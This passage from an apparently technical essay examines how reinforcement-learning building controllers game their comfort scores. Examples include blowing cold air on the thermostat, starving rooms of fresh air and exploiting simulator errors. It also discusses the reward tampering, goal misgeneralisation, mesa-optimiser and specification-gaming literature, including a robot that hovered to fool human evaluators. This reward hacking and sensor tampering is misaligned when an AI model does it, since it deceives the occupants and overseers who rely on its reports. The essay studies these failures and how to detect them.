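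Reporting the worst room alongside the average would expose that policy, as it did for the crowded Zone 6 in the Moroccan study. However, some rooms are hard to condition under any controller, and a faulty sensor can make a comfortable room look like the worst one. It is fairest to compare the worst room with the same room under the old controller.

Evaluators can rescore a test's records with stricter thresholds to see how much the result depends on the threshold the designer chose. Suppose a reward counts discomfort only when PPD exceeds 20%. A learned policy that holds PPD at 19% on hot afternoons and a PI loop that holds it at 8% both have no violations. With a threshold of 15%, the learned policy is in violation throughout those afternoons, while the PI loop still has no violations. This doesn't prove exploitation, because an efficient controller should work close to a limit that the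 owner really accepts. Rescoring also can't correct inaccurate readings.

### Replaying a policy in another simulator

A gain that comes from an error in one simulator should shrink in a second simulator with different equations, unless both contain the same error. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, for example, the near-zero compressor commands carried over from the surrogate to BOPTEST because BOPTEST accepted them too.

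When a policy seems to do something physically impossible, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce it. An engineer could write a short script that heats a room in five-minute bursts and run it in both simulators. If the saving appears only in the simulator whose heat pump has no minimum run time, the error is in that simulator's heat pump model.

Real equipment provides a stronger test. In *Experimental Comparison of Commercial Implementations of Guideline 36 and Legacy Controller Sequences*, Pertzborn and Galler (2026) connected a simulated building to physical equipment to test hand-written control sequences before anyone installs them. A similar rig with a real compressor would show whether the compressor can follow the near-zero commands. The rooms would still be simulated, so errors in the room model could remain.

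A learned model needs a different test, because it can forecast well and still be wrong about the effects of the controls. Luo and colleagues, whose controller ran two commercial cooling plants, found that their model's predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, since the conventional controller had rarely changed them. They took recorded moments, changed one setting at a time, and compared the model's response with the one they expected from engineers' knowledge and past data. At a cooling load of about 700 kW, for example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one, while at 2,800 kW it should use less. They used the average error over a few dozen such relationships as their main criterion for installing a new model. Such tests cover only the relationships that someone has specified. The hotel system's separate energy model corrected a similar fault.

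### What competitions show about scores

Contest entrants have a strong incentive to find weaknesses in a score, so organisers have to anticipate exploitation. *The first world championship in cybernetic building optimization* (2020) reports on a two-month contest in 2019 that tested how well people tune a building. The 33 teams each received a copy of the same simulated 10,000-square-metre office, and together they made 339 trial runs on the organisers' server. The simulator included details that many others leave out, such as the start-up time of heating and cooling plant and the flow through networks of pipes and ducts.

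The score combined two reductions relative to the building's default operation:

energy reduction = (default energy − new energy) / default energy

dissatisfaction reduction = (default dissatisfaction − new dissatisfaction) / default dissatisfaction

The championship's score was above zero only if both energy use and dissatisfaction fell, and it approached zero as either reduction did. The organisers chose this over a weighted sum, which can favour neglecting comfort or energy if the weights are badly chosen. The winning team cut energy use by 12.1% and dissatisfaction by 21.0%. Shutting down the heating, cooling and ventilation would have cut energy use by about 35%. If that shutdown doubled dissatisfaction, it would score zero under the championship's rule, but a weighted sum with 90% of the weight on energy would give it 0.215, against 0.130 for the winner.

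The rule doesn't protect every group of occupants. If two equally large tenants both start with 30% of their people dissatisfied, and the figure falls to 10% for one and rises to 37% for the other, overall dissatisfaction still falls by 22%, to 23.5%. Annual totals can also hide a bad month. Two teams relied on ventilation alone in April and November, and their monthly figures showed extremely high dissatisfaction. The rule also gives a score of zero to trade-offs that some owners would accept, such as a large energy saving for a very small loss of comfort.

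The organisers criticised their own measure of energy use because it included lighting and sockets, while heating, cooling and ventilation made up only about 35% of the total. Halving that 35% would have cut the measured total by only 17.5%, so teams had much less room to improve on energy than on comfort. They concluded that the score should leave out sockets and count lighting only near the windows, where the blinds affect it.

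In the first month, every run used the same random seed and therefore the same weather and occupant behaviour. In the second month, teams could connect their own control software, so the organisers had the server change the seed for every run to stop teams from tuning to known conditions. This made the scores hard to compare. Only three of the 17 teams that answered a survey had connected software, and the organisers decided that a fixed seed would have been better. Testing every entry on the same set of hidden conditions would have kept the scores comparable without revealing the weather.

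The Smart Buildings Challenge, whose final deadline is in January 2027, tests policies on six hidden buildings and five climates that don't appear in the training set. To maintain minimum ventilation, dampers stay at least 10% open, and a running air handler can recirculate at most 70% of its air. Goldfeder and colleagues say these limits prevent a policy from saving energy by shutting off all the air. However, a policy can switch an air handler off, and the score has no term for air quality, so on a mild day a policy could still gain by leaving people without fresh air. The organisers plan live trials at four sites after the contest.

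The ADRENALIN challenge of 2024 used BOPTEST, and its organisers also wanted solutions that would work in real buildings. *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) reports that it attracted 138 participants, but only 9% submitted valid solutions for the final stage. The successful controllers cut heating costs by 36 to 76% without compromising simulated comfort. In the coldest periods they used only 0 to 15% less energy, but each unit cost 34 to 62% less, mainly because they avoided expensive morning hours. Those savings depend on a price pattern that another building may not have.

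ADRENALIN's final stage used the same simulated buildings as the training stage, with slightly different boundary conditions. These changes could expose a controller tuned too closely to the training conditions, but not one that relied on an error in the simulated equipment. The organisers report that it was difficult to make a contest fair while promoting solutions that transfer to real buildings. The contest results come only from simulation, but SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinates the wider project, describes plans to try the best solutions in real buildings.

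### Limits outside the learned part

A developer can also put a limit outside the reward, so that no energy saving can compensate for breaking it. Luo and colleagues used this approach at a university and at a complex with shops, homes and a clinic. Their reward was the negative of the cooling plant's energy use. To protect comfort and equipment safety, they used 59 limits on settings, such as the lowest permitted water temperature, and 24 limits on sensor readings.

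Every five minutes, the controller searches up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all within the 59 limits. It discards those likely to push a reading past its limit, with an extra margin where the prediction is uncertain. The settings therefore always stay within their limits, but a reading can still break one if the prediction is wrong, so the plant's own management system adds safety checks. If the learned controller breaks a limit by too much, the conventional controller takes over.

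A list of limits protects only what is on it. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it hard to write every rule in advance. At these plants, the known mistakes mostly made the limits too strict. Some limits conflicted and left no permitted settings, and others ruled out settings that the conventional controller was using. The developers and managers then relaxed these limits.

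The savings of 9% and 13% come from three-month tests in which the learned and conventional controllers alternated daily. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. Two hours may be too short to remove the effect of stored heat, which can last for days. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, making it a strong baseline, and it broke the limits on readings about as often as the learned one did. The reward covers only the cooling plant, so it would not include any extra power that fans elsewhere in the building used when the chilled water was warmer.

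A limit on a reading inherits the sensor's error. If the sensor shows the true temperature plus an error b, then

reading ≤ limit

guarantees only that

true temperature ≤ limit − b

A sensor that reads 2 °F low has b = −2, so a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) on its reading is a limit of 47 °F on the actual temperature. Luo and colleagues describe a possible example. The 45 °F limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but each chiller followed its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading in the shared pipe to exactly 45 °F.

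Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for miscalibration, which it is if the chiller's sensor was reading high. But if the sensor in the shared pipe was reading low, the water was really at 47 °F and the controller was saving energy by exceeding the intended limit. In a separate example, recalibrating the chiller sensors made their readings jump, so a miscalibrated chiller sensor is plausible here too. A calibrated thermometer in the shared pipe would have shown which sensor was wrong.

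Raising the setpoint warms the water as much as it raises the reading, so this isn't sensor gaming. But it shows why sensor errors matter more under an optimiser. With the chiller set to 45 °F, the shared pipe would have read 43 °F, leaving a 2 °F margin. The learned controller used up that margin to save energy, so any error in the shared sensor became part of normal operation.

Luo and colleagues also found stuck sensors, sudden jumps in readings, and sensors that used different units from the limits. A limit of 45 meant in Fahrenheit would never take effect on a sensor that reports chilled water as 7 °C. One of their graphs provides a simple check for drift, since a chiller's own sensor and the one in the shared pipe should give nearly the same reading when only that chiller is running.

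### An audit of the office zone

No single check covers all the ways in which a controller could exploit the office zone's score:

| Exploit | Check that would expose it | Check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the plant idle because comfort has too little weight | Scoring an idle plant before training | Replay in a second simulator |
| Slowing the fan and letting the air go stale | Carbon dioxide meter | Temperature logger on a desk |
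| Blowing cold air on the thermostat | Temperature logger on a desk | Stricter limit on the thermostat's reading |
| Causing draughts while PMV stays at zero | Votes, or air speed measured at the desks | Recount using PPD |
| Neglecting a corner office | Reporting the worst room | Average over all rooms |
| Warming the room too late in the morning | Recount over the hours when people are in | Score limited to scheduled hours |
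| Drawing cooling from neighbouring rooms | Whole-building energy meter | Meter for one zone |
| Leaving heat in the walls | Month-long test | Three-day test |
| Heating in bursts that leave warm air at the ceiling | Airflow simulator, or a logger on a desk | Second simulator with one temperature per room |
| Trusting a model that gets the valve's effect wrong | Changing one setting at a time in the model | Forecast accuracy under the old controller |

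Suppose the learned controller uses a fifth less cooling energy than the PI loop in summer, while the thermostat stays at 24 °C under both. The developer first scores an idle plant. It does much worse than the PI loop, so the saving probably doesn't come from a comfort penalty that is too weak. A desk logger then records two weeks under each controller:

| Controller | Thermostat | Desk | Difference |
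|---|---|---|---|
| PI loop | 24 °C | 24.9 °C | 0.9 °C |
| Learned | 24 °C | 27.4 °C | 3.4 °C |

A difference of 0.9 °C under both controllers would mean only that the thermostat was poorly placed, but the learned controller has made the error larger. To find out how, the developer returns the room to 24.9 °C and turns the air vanes towards the thermostat by hand. The reading drops at once while the desk temperature stays the same, which confirms that the position of the vanes can distort the reading.

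The developer can then fix the vanes in place or move the thermostat out of their airflow, and retrain the policy. The developer also has to redo the energy comparison, because at least part of the original saving came from a warmer room.

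## Where the search for a high score takes place

The audit of the office zone shows that aiming the vanes distorts the thermostat's reading, but it doesn't show when the vane position was chosen. A training program may have compared the positions months earlier, or the controller may compare them again every five minutes. Which one it is affects what happens when the room changes and which repair will work.

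### Four kinds of controller

The same exploit could appear in several kinds of controller. In the table, "parameters" means the numbers in a policy's neural network that training adjusts.

| Controller | What is optimised | When | Information about the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | A switching rule, by an engineer | At design | The current reading |
| Frozen policy | The policy's parameters | During training | The current reading, plus any pattern from training that shaped the parameters |
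| Policy that keeps learning | The policy's parameters | During training and after installation | The same, plus the recorded results of commands on site |
| MPC planner | The settings for the next few hours | At every step | The current reading, plus a model that predicts later readings |

Most learned controllers in real buildings run frozen policies. Ali and colleagues compare their hotel system with five others, only one of which had learned online while running real equipment, and that was in a laboratory. Some controllers combine two kinds of search. For example, Luo and colleagues' cooling-plant controller compares settings at every step, using networks fitted in earlier training.

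### Moving the sensor

To see how the four differ, suppose each runs the office zone and has a score that depends on the thermostat's reading. When the developers trained the policies and built the planner's model, the thermostat hung on the left wall. Aiming the cold jet there let the room reach about 27 °C while the thermostat read 24 °C. After installation, somebody moves the thermostat to the right wall, where the vanes can also aim the jet.

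The fixed thermostat doesn't control the vanes, so it has no learned aiming behavior to carry over. Its error may change because the air at the right wall may be warmer or cooler, but that would happen to any controller.

If the thermostat never moved during training, the frozen policy keeps aiming the jet left. The jet now cools a bare wall, and the reading rises towards the true room temperature. If the policy opens the cooling valve when the reading rises, the room returns to about 24 °C and the occupants are comfortable again. The fault would no longer appear in a temperature log, and only a record of the vane positions would show that the policy still aims left. Moving the thermostat back would return the room to 27 °C.

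Training with the thermostat in many places could produce a frozen policy that still aims the vanes correctly after the thermostat is moved. The policy would need either an input that gives the thermostat's position or a memory of how recent readings responded to the vanes.

The policy that keeps learning also aims left at first. Aiming left no longer improves the score, so its updates weaken the habit. It starts aiming right only after it has tried that direction and recorded a lower reading. An anchor like the one in the hotel system would slow this change.

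Its records also have to be accurate. Mulayim and colleagues warn that a network fault can stop a command from reaching the equipment while the log records it as carried out. If the vane motor jammed and the log still showed the move, the controller could wrongly learn that aiming right has no effect. An MPC planner with a fixed model would lose one action to the same fault, but its model would not change. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the device before using the data for training.

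If somebody has entered the thermostat's new position in the planner's model, the planner aims the jet to the right at its next step, without needing any experience of the new arrangement. With an outdated model, it keeps aiming left, as the frozen policy does. With a model that treats the air as fully mixed, it would never have aimed the jet at all. An observer who sees the vanes stay put therefore can't tell from that which kind of controller is running.

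### Experiments that changed sensors or conditions

Nobody appears to have run this test in a building. The closest experiment used a simulated fluid flow. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained policies to calm a chaotic one-dimensional flow using eight fixed sensors and four actuators. When they then shifted the sensors at random, typically by about 2% of the length of the flow, the policies earned much less reward.

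One type of policy received the sensors' positions as an input but still did worse, because those positions had never varied during training. When Akhare and colleagues varied them, the same type of policy performed far better with shifted sensors. They found the same pattern for air flowing over a wing. The reward depended on the whole flow or on the forces on the wing, so these policies were not gaming their sensors. The experiment supports the prediction that a frozen policy depends on the sensor layout it was trained with, but it doesn't show that an exploit can keep working after the sensors are moved.

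*Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that handles faulty readings before they reach the learned controller. One network generates temperature estimates that allow for possible faults, a second selects the estimate it scores as most accurate, and the controller acts on that estimate. Under a variety of simulated faults, the system significantly reduced temperature violations without losing energy efficiency.

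*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) compared a controller that planned with a learned model to one that had no model. The test changed the temperature setpoint instead of the sensor, moving it up, then down, then back to its original value. The controller with a model adapted quickly. The one without a model did poorly because its stored estimates of future reward were based on the old setpoint, and by the time it had begun to learn new ones, the setpoint had changed again.

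A policy's inputs can matter as much as whether it keeps learning. In simulations of an office building in Turin, developers trained heating policies with the office empty on Sundays, then tested them with people there. A frozen policy that relied on the clock and the day of the week left the office too cold every Sunday for six weeks. A copy that kept learning reached acceptable temperatures from the third week. Another frozen policy, which received the number of hours until people would arrive, handled the change without further learning.

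Learning on site can be expensive. Brandi, Fiorentini and Capozzoli (2022), in *Comparison of online and offline deep reinforcement learning with model predictive control*, simulated a chiller and a cold-water tank serving an office. A policy that learned from scratch on site had 160% higher costs during its first four weeks, but came within 3.6% of the model-based controllers in the last month. A policy that only had to adjust to a moved thermostat would start from a better position, so four weeks is at most a rough guide to how long it would need.

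### What training leaves in the policy

People often describe a trained controller as trying to maximise its reward. For a frozen policy this can be misleading, as the rule behind a common family of training methods shows. In its simplest form, each update is

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size, and A measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. PPO uses a refined version of this rule.

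In the office zone, a cold jet on the thermostat makes A positive, so the update makes "vanes left" more likely in similar conditions. Thousands of such updates produce a habit. The reward affects the policy only through A, and updates stop once the developer freezes the policy. The installed policy only has to respond to a high reading on a warm afternoon with "vanes left", and it may contain nothing that represents the reward, the thermostat or the true room temperature.

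Training also favours anything that always accompanies a high reward. While the thermostat hung on the left wall, "aim at the thermostat" and "aim left" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either rule. If the thermostat is on another wall, the two rules aim in different directions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between systems that have been optimised and systems that optimise. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. By this definition the MPC planner is an optimiser and the thermostat isn't. A frozen policy may or may not be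 one, because the definition depends on a system's internal workings, not its behaviour.

### Policies that learn to search

A training method that does no planning can still produce a policy that plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a policy a mesa-optimiser, and they warn that its internal objective may differ from the reward. They use a simple model to explain when training would favour one. Suppose the policy faces N situations that each need different behaviour. Training has a total effort P to spend, and building a policy that can apply effort x of its own uses up f(x) of it. Each situation then receives

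(P − f(x)) / N + x

Adding one unit to x is worthwhile if it raises f(x) by less than N. For one office with a thermostat in one place, N is small and a fixed rule is probably more efficient. Training across thousands of different rooms makes N larger, which favors internal search. Memory should also favor it, since a recurrent network can carry earlier calculations forward and build on them. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and in 2019 they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

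Researchers have since found good evidence of planning inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network trained without a model of the game. They located its plans inside the network, and altering those plans changed its moves. The planning strongly resembled a search from both ends of the problem at once.

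*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites another sign of planning: the solve rate rose by 4.7% when the network received the first observation ten times. The repetition gave the network more computation before it had to move, which would not have helped if it relied on a fixed set of responses.

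Some building controllers have a memory that could support this. The policy that Ali and colleagues built receives a summary of the last twenty states, actions and rewards, which cover 100 minutes. If a policy with such a memory also controlled the vanes, and its developer trained it with the thermostat in many places, it could learn to turn the vanes, detect which direction lowered the reading, and hold that direction. It would then adjust to a moved thermostat within a few steps, even with frozen parameters.

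This wouldn't prove that the policy was searching, because a simple rule such as "if the reading doesn't fall, turn the vanes the other way" would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look for plans inside the network and alter them, as Bush and colleagues did. Nobody appears to have done this with a building controller. Planning far ahead is also less useful in an office than in Sokoban, since a poor valve setting is usually easy to reverse.

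### A faulty reward or a wrong goal

In the moved-sensor test, the reward is at fault because it scores the thermostat's reading instead of conditions in the room. A policy can also go wrong when the reward is sound. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, gave this problem its first formal definition. As *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the definition, a policy that earned a high reward in training still acts capably in a new environment but earns a low reward there because it appears to pursue a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a policy trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might head for other red objects.

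In an office, the developer might compute the reward from the true temperature at the desks, using a simulator in which the wall is always at the same temperature. The policy learns to hold the wall thermostat at 24 °C. In the real office the afternoon sun warms the thermostat, and the policy cools the desks to 22 °C. The possible faults are as follows:

| Reward computed from | Result in the real office | Score under that reward | Fault |
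|---|---|---|---|
| Wall reading | Wall 24 °C, desks 22 °C | High | The reward |
| Desk temperature | Wall 24 °C, desks 22 °C | Low | The goal the policy learned |
| Desk temperature | Wall and desks both far from 24 °C | Low | The policy's competence |

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), drawing on Langosco et al. and Shah et al., calls the last case capability misgeneralisation. The frozen policy that keeps blowing on a bare wall fits none of the three rows. If it opens the cooling valve when the reading rises, it still holds the thermostat near 24 °C, and its score falls only because cooling the room properly takes more energy.

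The cases in the first two rows look identical to anyone in the office. In this simulator, they could even involve the same policy, since both rewards give the same number at every training step. They differ in the formula the developer wrote, so the policy's behaviour can't show which label applies. With a desk logger, the developer can find out by calculating what the training reward would have been in the real office.

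Calling the second row a wrong goal also assumes that the policy could have done better. If its only input is the wall reading, it cannot detect the sun's effect. The developer should add a desk sensor or a measure of sunlight to the inputs and retrain before drawing that conclusion.

Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training can reduce goal misgeneralisation, but ordinary variation may not be enough. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies still learned the wrong goal under standard domain randomisation. Methods based on regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score in the same environment, were more robust, though not in every case. If the sun strikes the thermostat in 1% of simulated rooms and the resulting mistake lowers the score there by 10 points, the average score falls by only 0.1, but a method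 that targets the largest regret would select those rooms for further training.

None of this repairs a faulty reward. If the score still depends on the thermostat's reading, training with the thermostat in many places could produce a policy that finds it anywhere in the room and blows on it. Similarly, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that when the reward used in planning is biased, a more accurate model of the environment can make the planner's behaviour worse. An MPC planner with a precise model of the jet and the thermostat's exact position would be the most effective of the four at keeping the reading at 24 °C in a room that is too warm.

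## Whether gaming a metric makes a controller an agent

A frozen policy and an MPC planner can both leave an office at about 27 °C while its thermostat reads 24 °C. One engineer might conclude that somebody wrote a bad score. Another might conclude that the controller is pursuing a low reading, which would make it an agent in the usual sense of a system that acts to bring about a goal. The engineers could agree on every temperature in the log and still disagree about how the controller would behave after a change to the room.

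### The case that only the specification failed

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their definition doesn't mention beliefs or desires. In one of their examples, human evaluators rewarded a robot for grasping an object, and the robot learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

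Gaming a metric is by itself weak evidence of a goal, because processes without goals do it too. When researchers bred simulated creatures for speed, some evolved to be tall and scored well by falling over. Curve fitting can have a similar result. One of the personal comfort models described earlier apparently reached high accuracy by always giving the same answer, but nobody would call it an agent.

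Evolution and curve fitting both search through candidates, so these cases show that a search can produce something without a goal, but not that every product of a search lacks one. A model predictive control (MPC) planner, for example, may have a goal, because it compares plans against its score at every step.

### Incentives to control the reading and the room

Causal diagrams can locate the fault without any reference to how the controller works. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a task as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. One variable is the decision and at least one is the utility, which a good decision maximises. An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

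E[utility if X took the value that decision d would give it] ≠ E[utility]

for some decision d, leaving out d's effects on everything else. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. In the office, leaving energy aside, the arrows are:

- vanes and valve → jet's share of the air at the thermostat → reading → reward
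- vanes and valve → room temperature → reading → reward
- room temperature → occupants' comfort

In the diagram, the controller can have an incentive to control the reading, the jet's share and the room temperature, but not the occupants' comfort, because no arrow leads from comfort to the reward. It can have an incentive to control the room temperature only because that temperature affects the reading.

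Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives, so the developer also needs numbers to compare them. In the earlier example, turning the vanes lowered the reading from 24 to 22.2 °C. To get the same drop by cooling alone, the controller would have to make the room 2 °C cooler, which uses far more energy.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward's input from other ways of gaming it. Aiming the jet at the sensor is input tampering, because it changes how the reading relates to the room. Leaving a heat pump idle because the reward gives discomfort too little weight is ordinary gaming, since the sensor still works as intended. They also stress that a causal influence diagram can show that an incentive is absent but can't prove that one is present,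 because its arrows represent only possible influences.

Now suppose the developer computes the reward from the desk temperature. The thermostat reading then affects the reward only through the controller's later decisions. In such cases, according to the same paper, the only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative. Aiming a jet at the thermostat would usually make the reading less informative, so the incentive to do so disappears.

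A diagram can also omit a path that gives a system an incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a proposed recommender system whose reward came from a model that predicts a user's clicks. The original diagram showed no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit the click model to past behaviour, its predictions depend partly on how recommendations change people, and the system can adapt to that. A comfort model refitted to occupants' complaints could have the same flaw, because people stop complaining when nothing changes.

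These incentives depend on the score and the building, so they are the same whether an engineer, a training program or a planner chooses the vane position. This supports the view that the specification is at fault. But an incentive diagram describes optimal policies, and doesn't show how an installed controller will respond when the room changes.

### The case for agency

An engineer who knows that a reward is faulty can infer that some unwanted behaviour would score well, but can't tell which behaviour to expect, even from a list of the thousands of numbers in the policy's network. The description "it keeps the thermostat reading down with as little energy as it can" allows a useful prediction. If a developer fixes the vanes in place and retrains the controller, an engineer who uses this description will check whether the controller has found another way to cool the thermostat, such as short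 bursts from a nearby outlet. When a system reliably succeeds by means that nobody foresaw, that is good evidence for treating it as goal-seeking.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The stance is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than a desire to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the setpoint" are about equally simple descriptions. The stance is especially suitable for a game-playing computer. The paper gives the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can play well without searching ahead, and "it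 wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

By this standard, the jet-aiming controller qualifies as an agent more easily than a thermostat does, because its mechanism is harder to describe but its apparent goal can be stated just as briefly.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, argued that even a simple thermostat can believe that a room is too cold, too hot or about right. McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so conveys the same information as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy thought it most useful for machines whose structure is poorly understood, a description that fits a trained network better than a thermostat. On this account, the jet-aiming controller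 falsely believes that the room is about right.

On both accounts, the controller has a kind of agency, but a thermostat that has never gamed anything has nearly as much. Both accounts also depend on successful predictions. If somebody moves the thermostat and the controller still points the vanes at the wall where it used to be, the prediction from the goal-seeking description was wrong.

### Two measures of behaviour

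Orseau and colleagues turned the stance into a calculation. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the candidate agents, and D is the same average over the candidate devices.

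One test compared agent and device explanations for the movements of a triangle on a grid with coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, a device was hundreds of millions of times more likely. The rule "turn when facing a wall" also explained a wall-following triangle better than an agent did, though its movement might look purposeful.

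MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a simple rule. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then find which of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

G = average of ln(probability the model gives the chosen action) − ln(1/n)

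If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, G = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. G reaches its maximum, 0.69, if the mouse always goes towards the cheese.

Both formulas can be applied to a controller that makes 20 choices between aiming left and aiming right. Suppose the only candidate goal is to cool the thermostat, and the candidate devices can't detect where it hangs:

| Thermostat | Vanes | Probability of an agent | G per decision |
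|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | Always left | 50% | 0.69 |
| Ten times on each side | Always left | 0.0005% | 0 |
| Ten times on each side | Always towards it | 99.9995% | 0.69 |

The measures disagree when the thermostat never moves. "Aim left" and "aim at the thermostat" explain the behaviour equally well, so Orseau and colleagues' formula leaves the odds between them even. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is at its maximum because any consistent habit that happens to serve the goal beats random choice. Once the thermostat moves, the measures agree. The third row still doesn't prove that the controller is pursuing a goal, because a device with a memory could behave the same way.

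The goal-directedness measure also does not reliably identify the goal, because a policy that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as high as one that always does the best. If aiming at the thermostat always leaves the desks too warm and aiming away never does, the controller in the first row has G = 0.69 both for cooling the thermostat and for keeping the desks comfortable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the measure a negative sign when a policy does worse than chance, which would fix this.

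One of their theorems helps to distinguish pursuing the thermostat's reading from pursuing the room's temperature. If a controller can affect a target only through some intermediate variable, and nothing else links the two, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. When the thermostat is well placed, the plant can change the reading only by changing the room's temperature, so a controller that strongly pursues the reading must appear to pursue the room's temperature at least as strongly. A jet of air on the thermostat gives the plant a second way to change the reading, and the theorem no longer applies.

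Reaching an easy goal provides little evidence that a controller is pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success in a small grid world, the optimal policy's measured goal-directedness towards the reward fell because more policies could do well by accident. Similarly, the sbsim test on a mild July day couldn't show that a controller was pursuing comfort, because even the lowest settings kept everyone comfortable.

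### Whether the controller would adapt

A vane jammed on the left would get the same results as the policy in the table's first row. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem for Orseau and colleagues' approach, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They add that the approach has little evidence to use when a system has very few possible behaviours, which is why the first row ends in a tie.

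Their own definition of an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn of the change. In their example, a mouse usually finds cheese on the right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left and the mouse learns this, it goes left instead.

To apply the definition to the office, an engineer could swap two wires in the vane motor so that the command "left" turns the vanes right. The jammed vane doesn't respond to either command. The frozen policy still sends "left", so by this definition it isn't an agent. If the developer retrains it, the new policy sends "right", so training and policy together are an agent. An MPC planner also qualifies if somebody corrects its model or it can learn the correction itself.

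Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat. If the heater started cooling the room, a thermostat already built wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. They conclude that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. By this definition, the hotel valve system arguably contains an agent because it updates its policy every night, even though the policy stays the same all day.

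The method can also distinguish a goal from a means. A developer cuts the link from the room's temperature to the thermostat, changes how the plant affects that temperature, and retrains the controller. If changing the plant's effect no longer alters the trained policy, the room's temperature was only a means of changing the thermostat's reading.

### Two descriptions for two questions

A third view is that "the specification failed" and "the controller is an agent" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. The first explains why aiming the jet earns a high score, while the second concerns what the controller will do when conditions change. For example, an MPC planner whose score uses an accurate desk temperature is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition but does not game its score, while a frozen policy that aims the jet games its score but is not an agent by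 that definition.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this view. It argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, the set of choices an observer makes before measuring. SAC, the learning algorithm in many of the building studies, illustrates this dependence. It trains an "actor" network to choose actions and a "critic" network to predict future reward. For a simple system of this type, Kenton and colleagues found two agents with different objectives in a detailed diagram and a single agent in a coarser one, although both diagrams were accurate.

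Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure such as MacDermott and colleagues' shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One problem is how finely to specify a goal. The jet-aiming controller might be keeping the reading at 24 °C, keeping it there on working afternoons, or keeping cold air on the left wall, and its behaviour in the original room fits all three. Another problem is that systems influence one another. If two neighbouring zones have separate controllers, the best setting for each depends on what the other does, and the calculations can grow exponentially.

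The argument is strong against a universal scale of agency but weaker against a specific test. An engineer can distinguish between those three descriptions by moving the thermostat or recording data over a weekend. Once the engineer has decided which variables and changes matter, there is a definite answer to whether the policy adapts.

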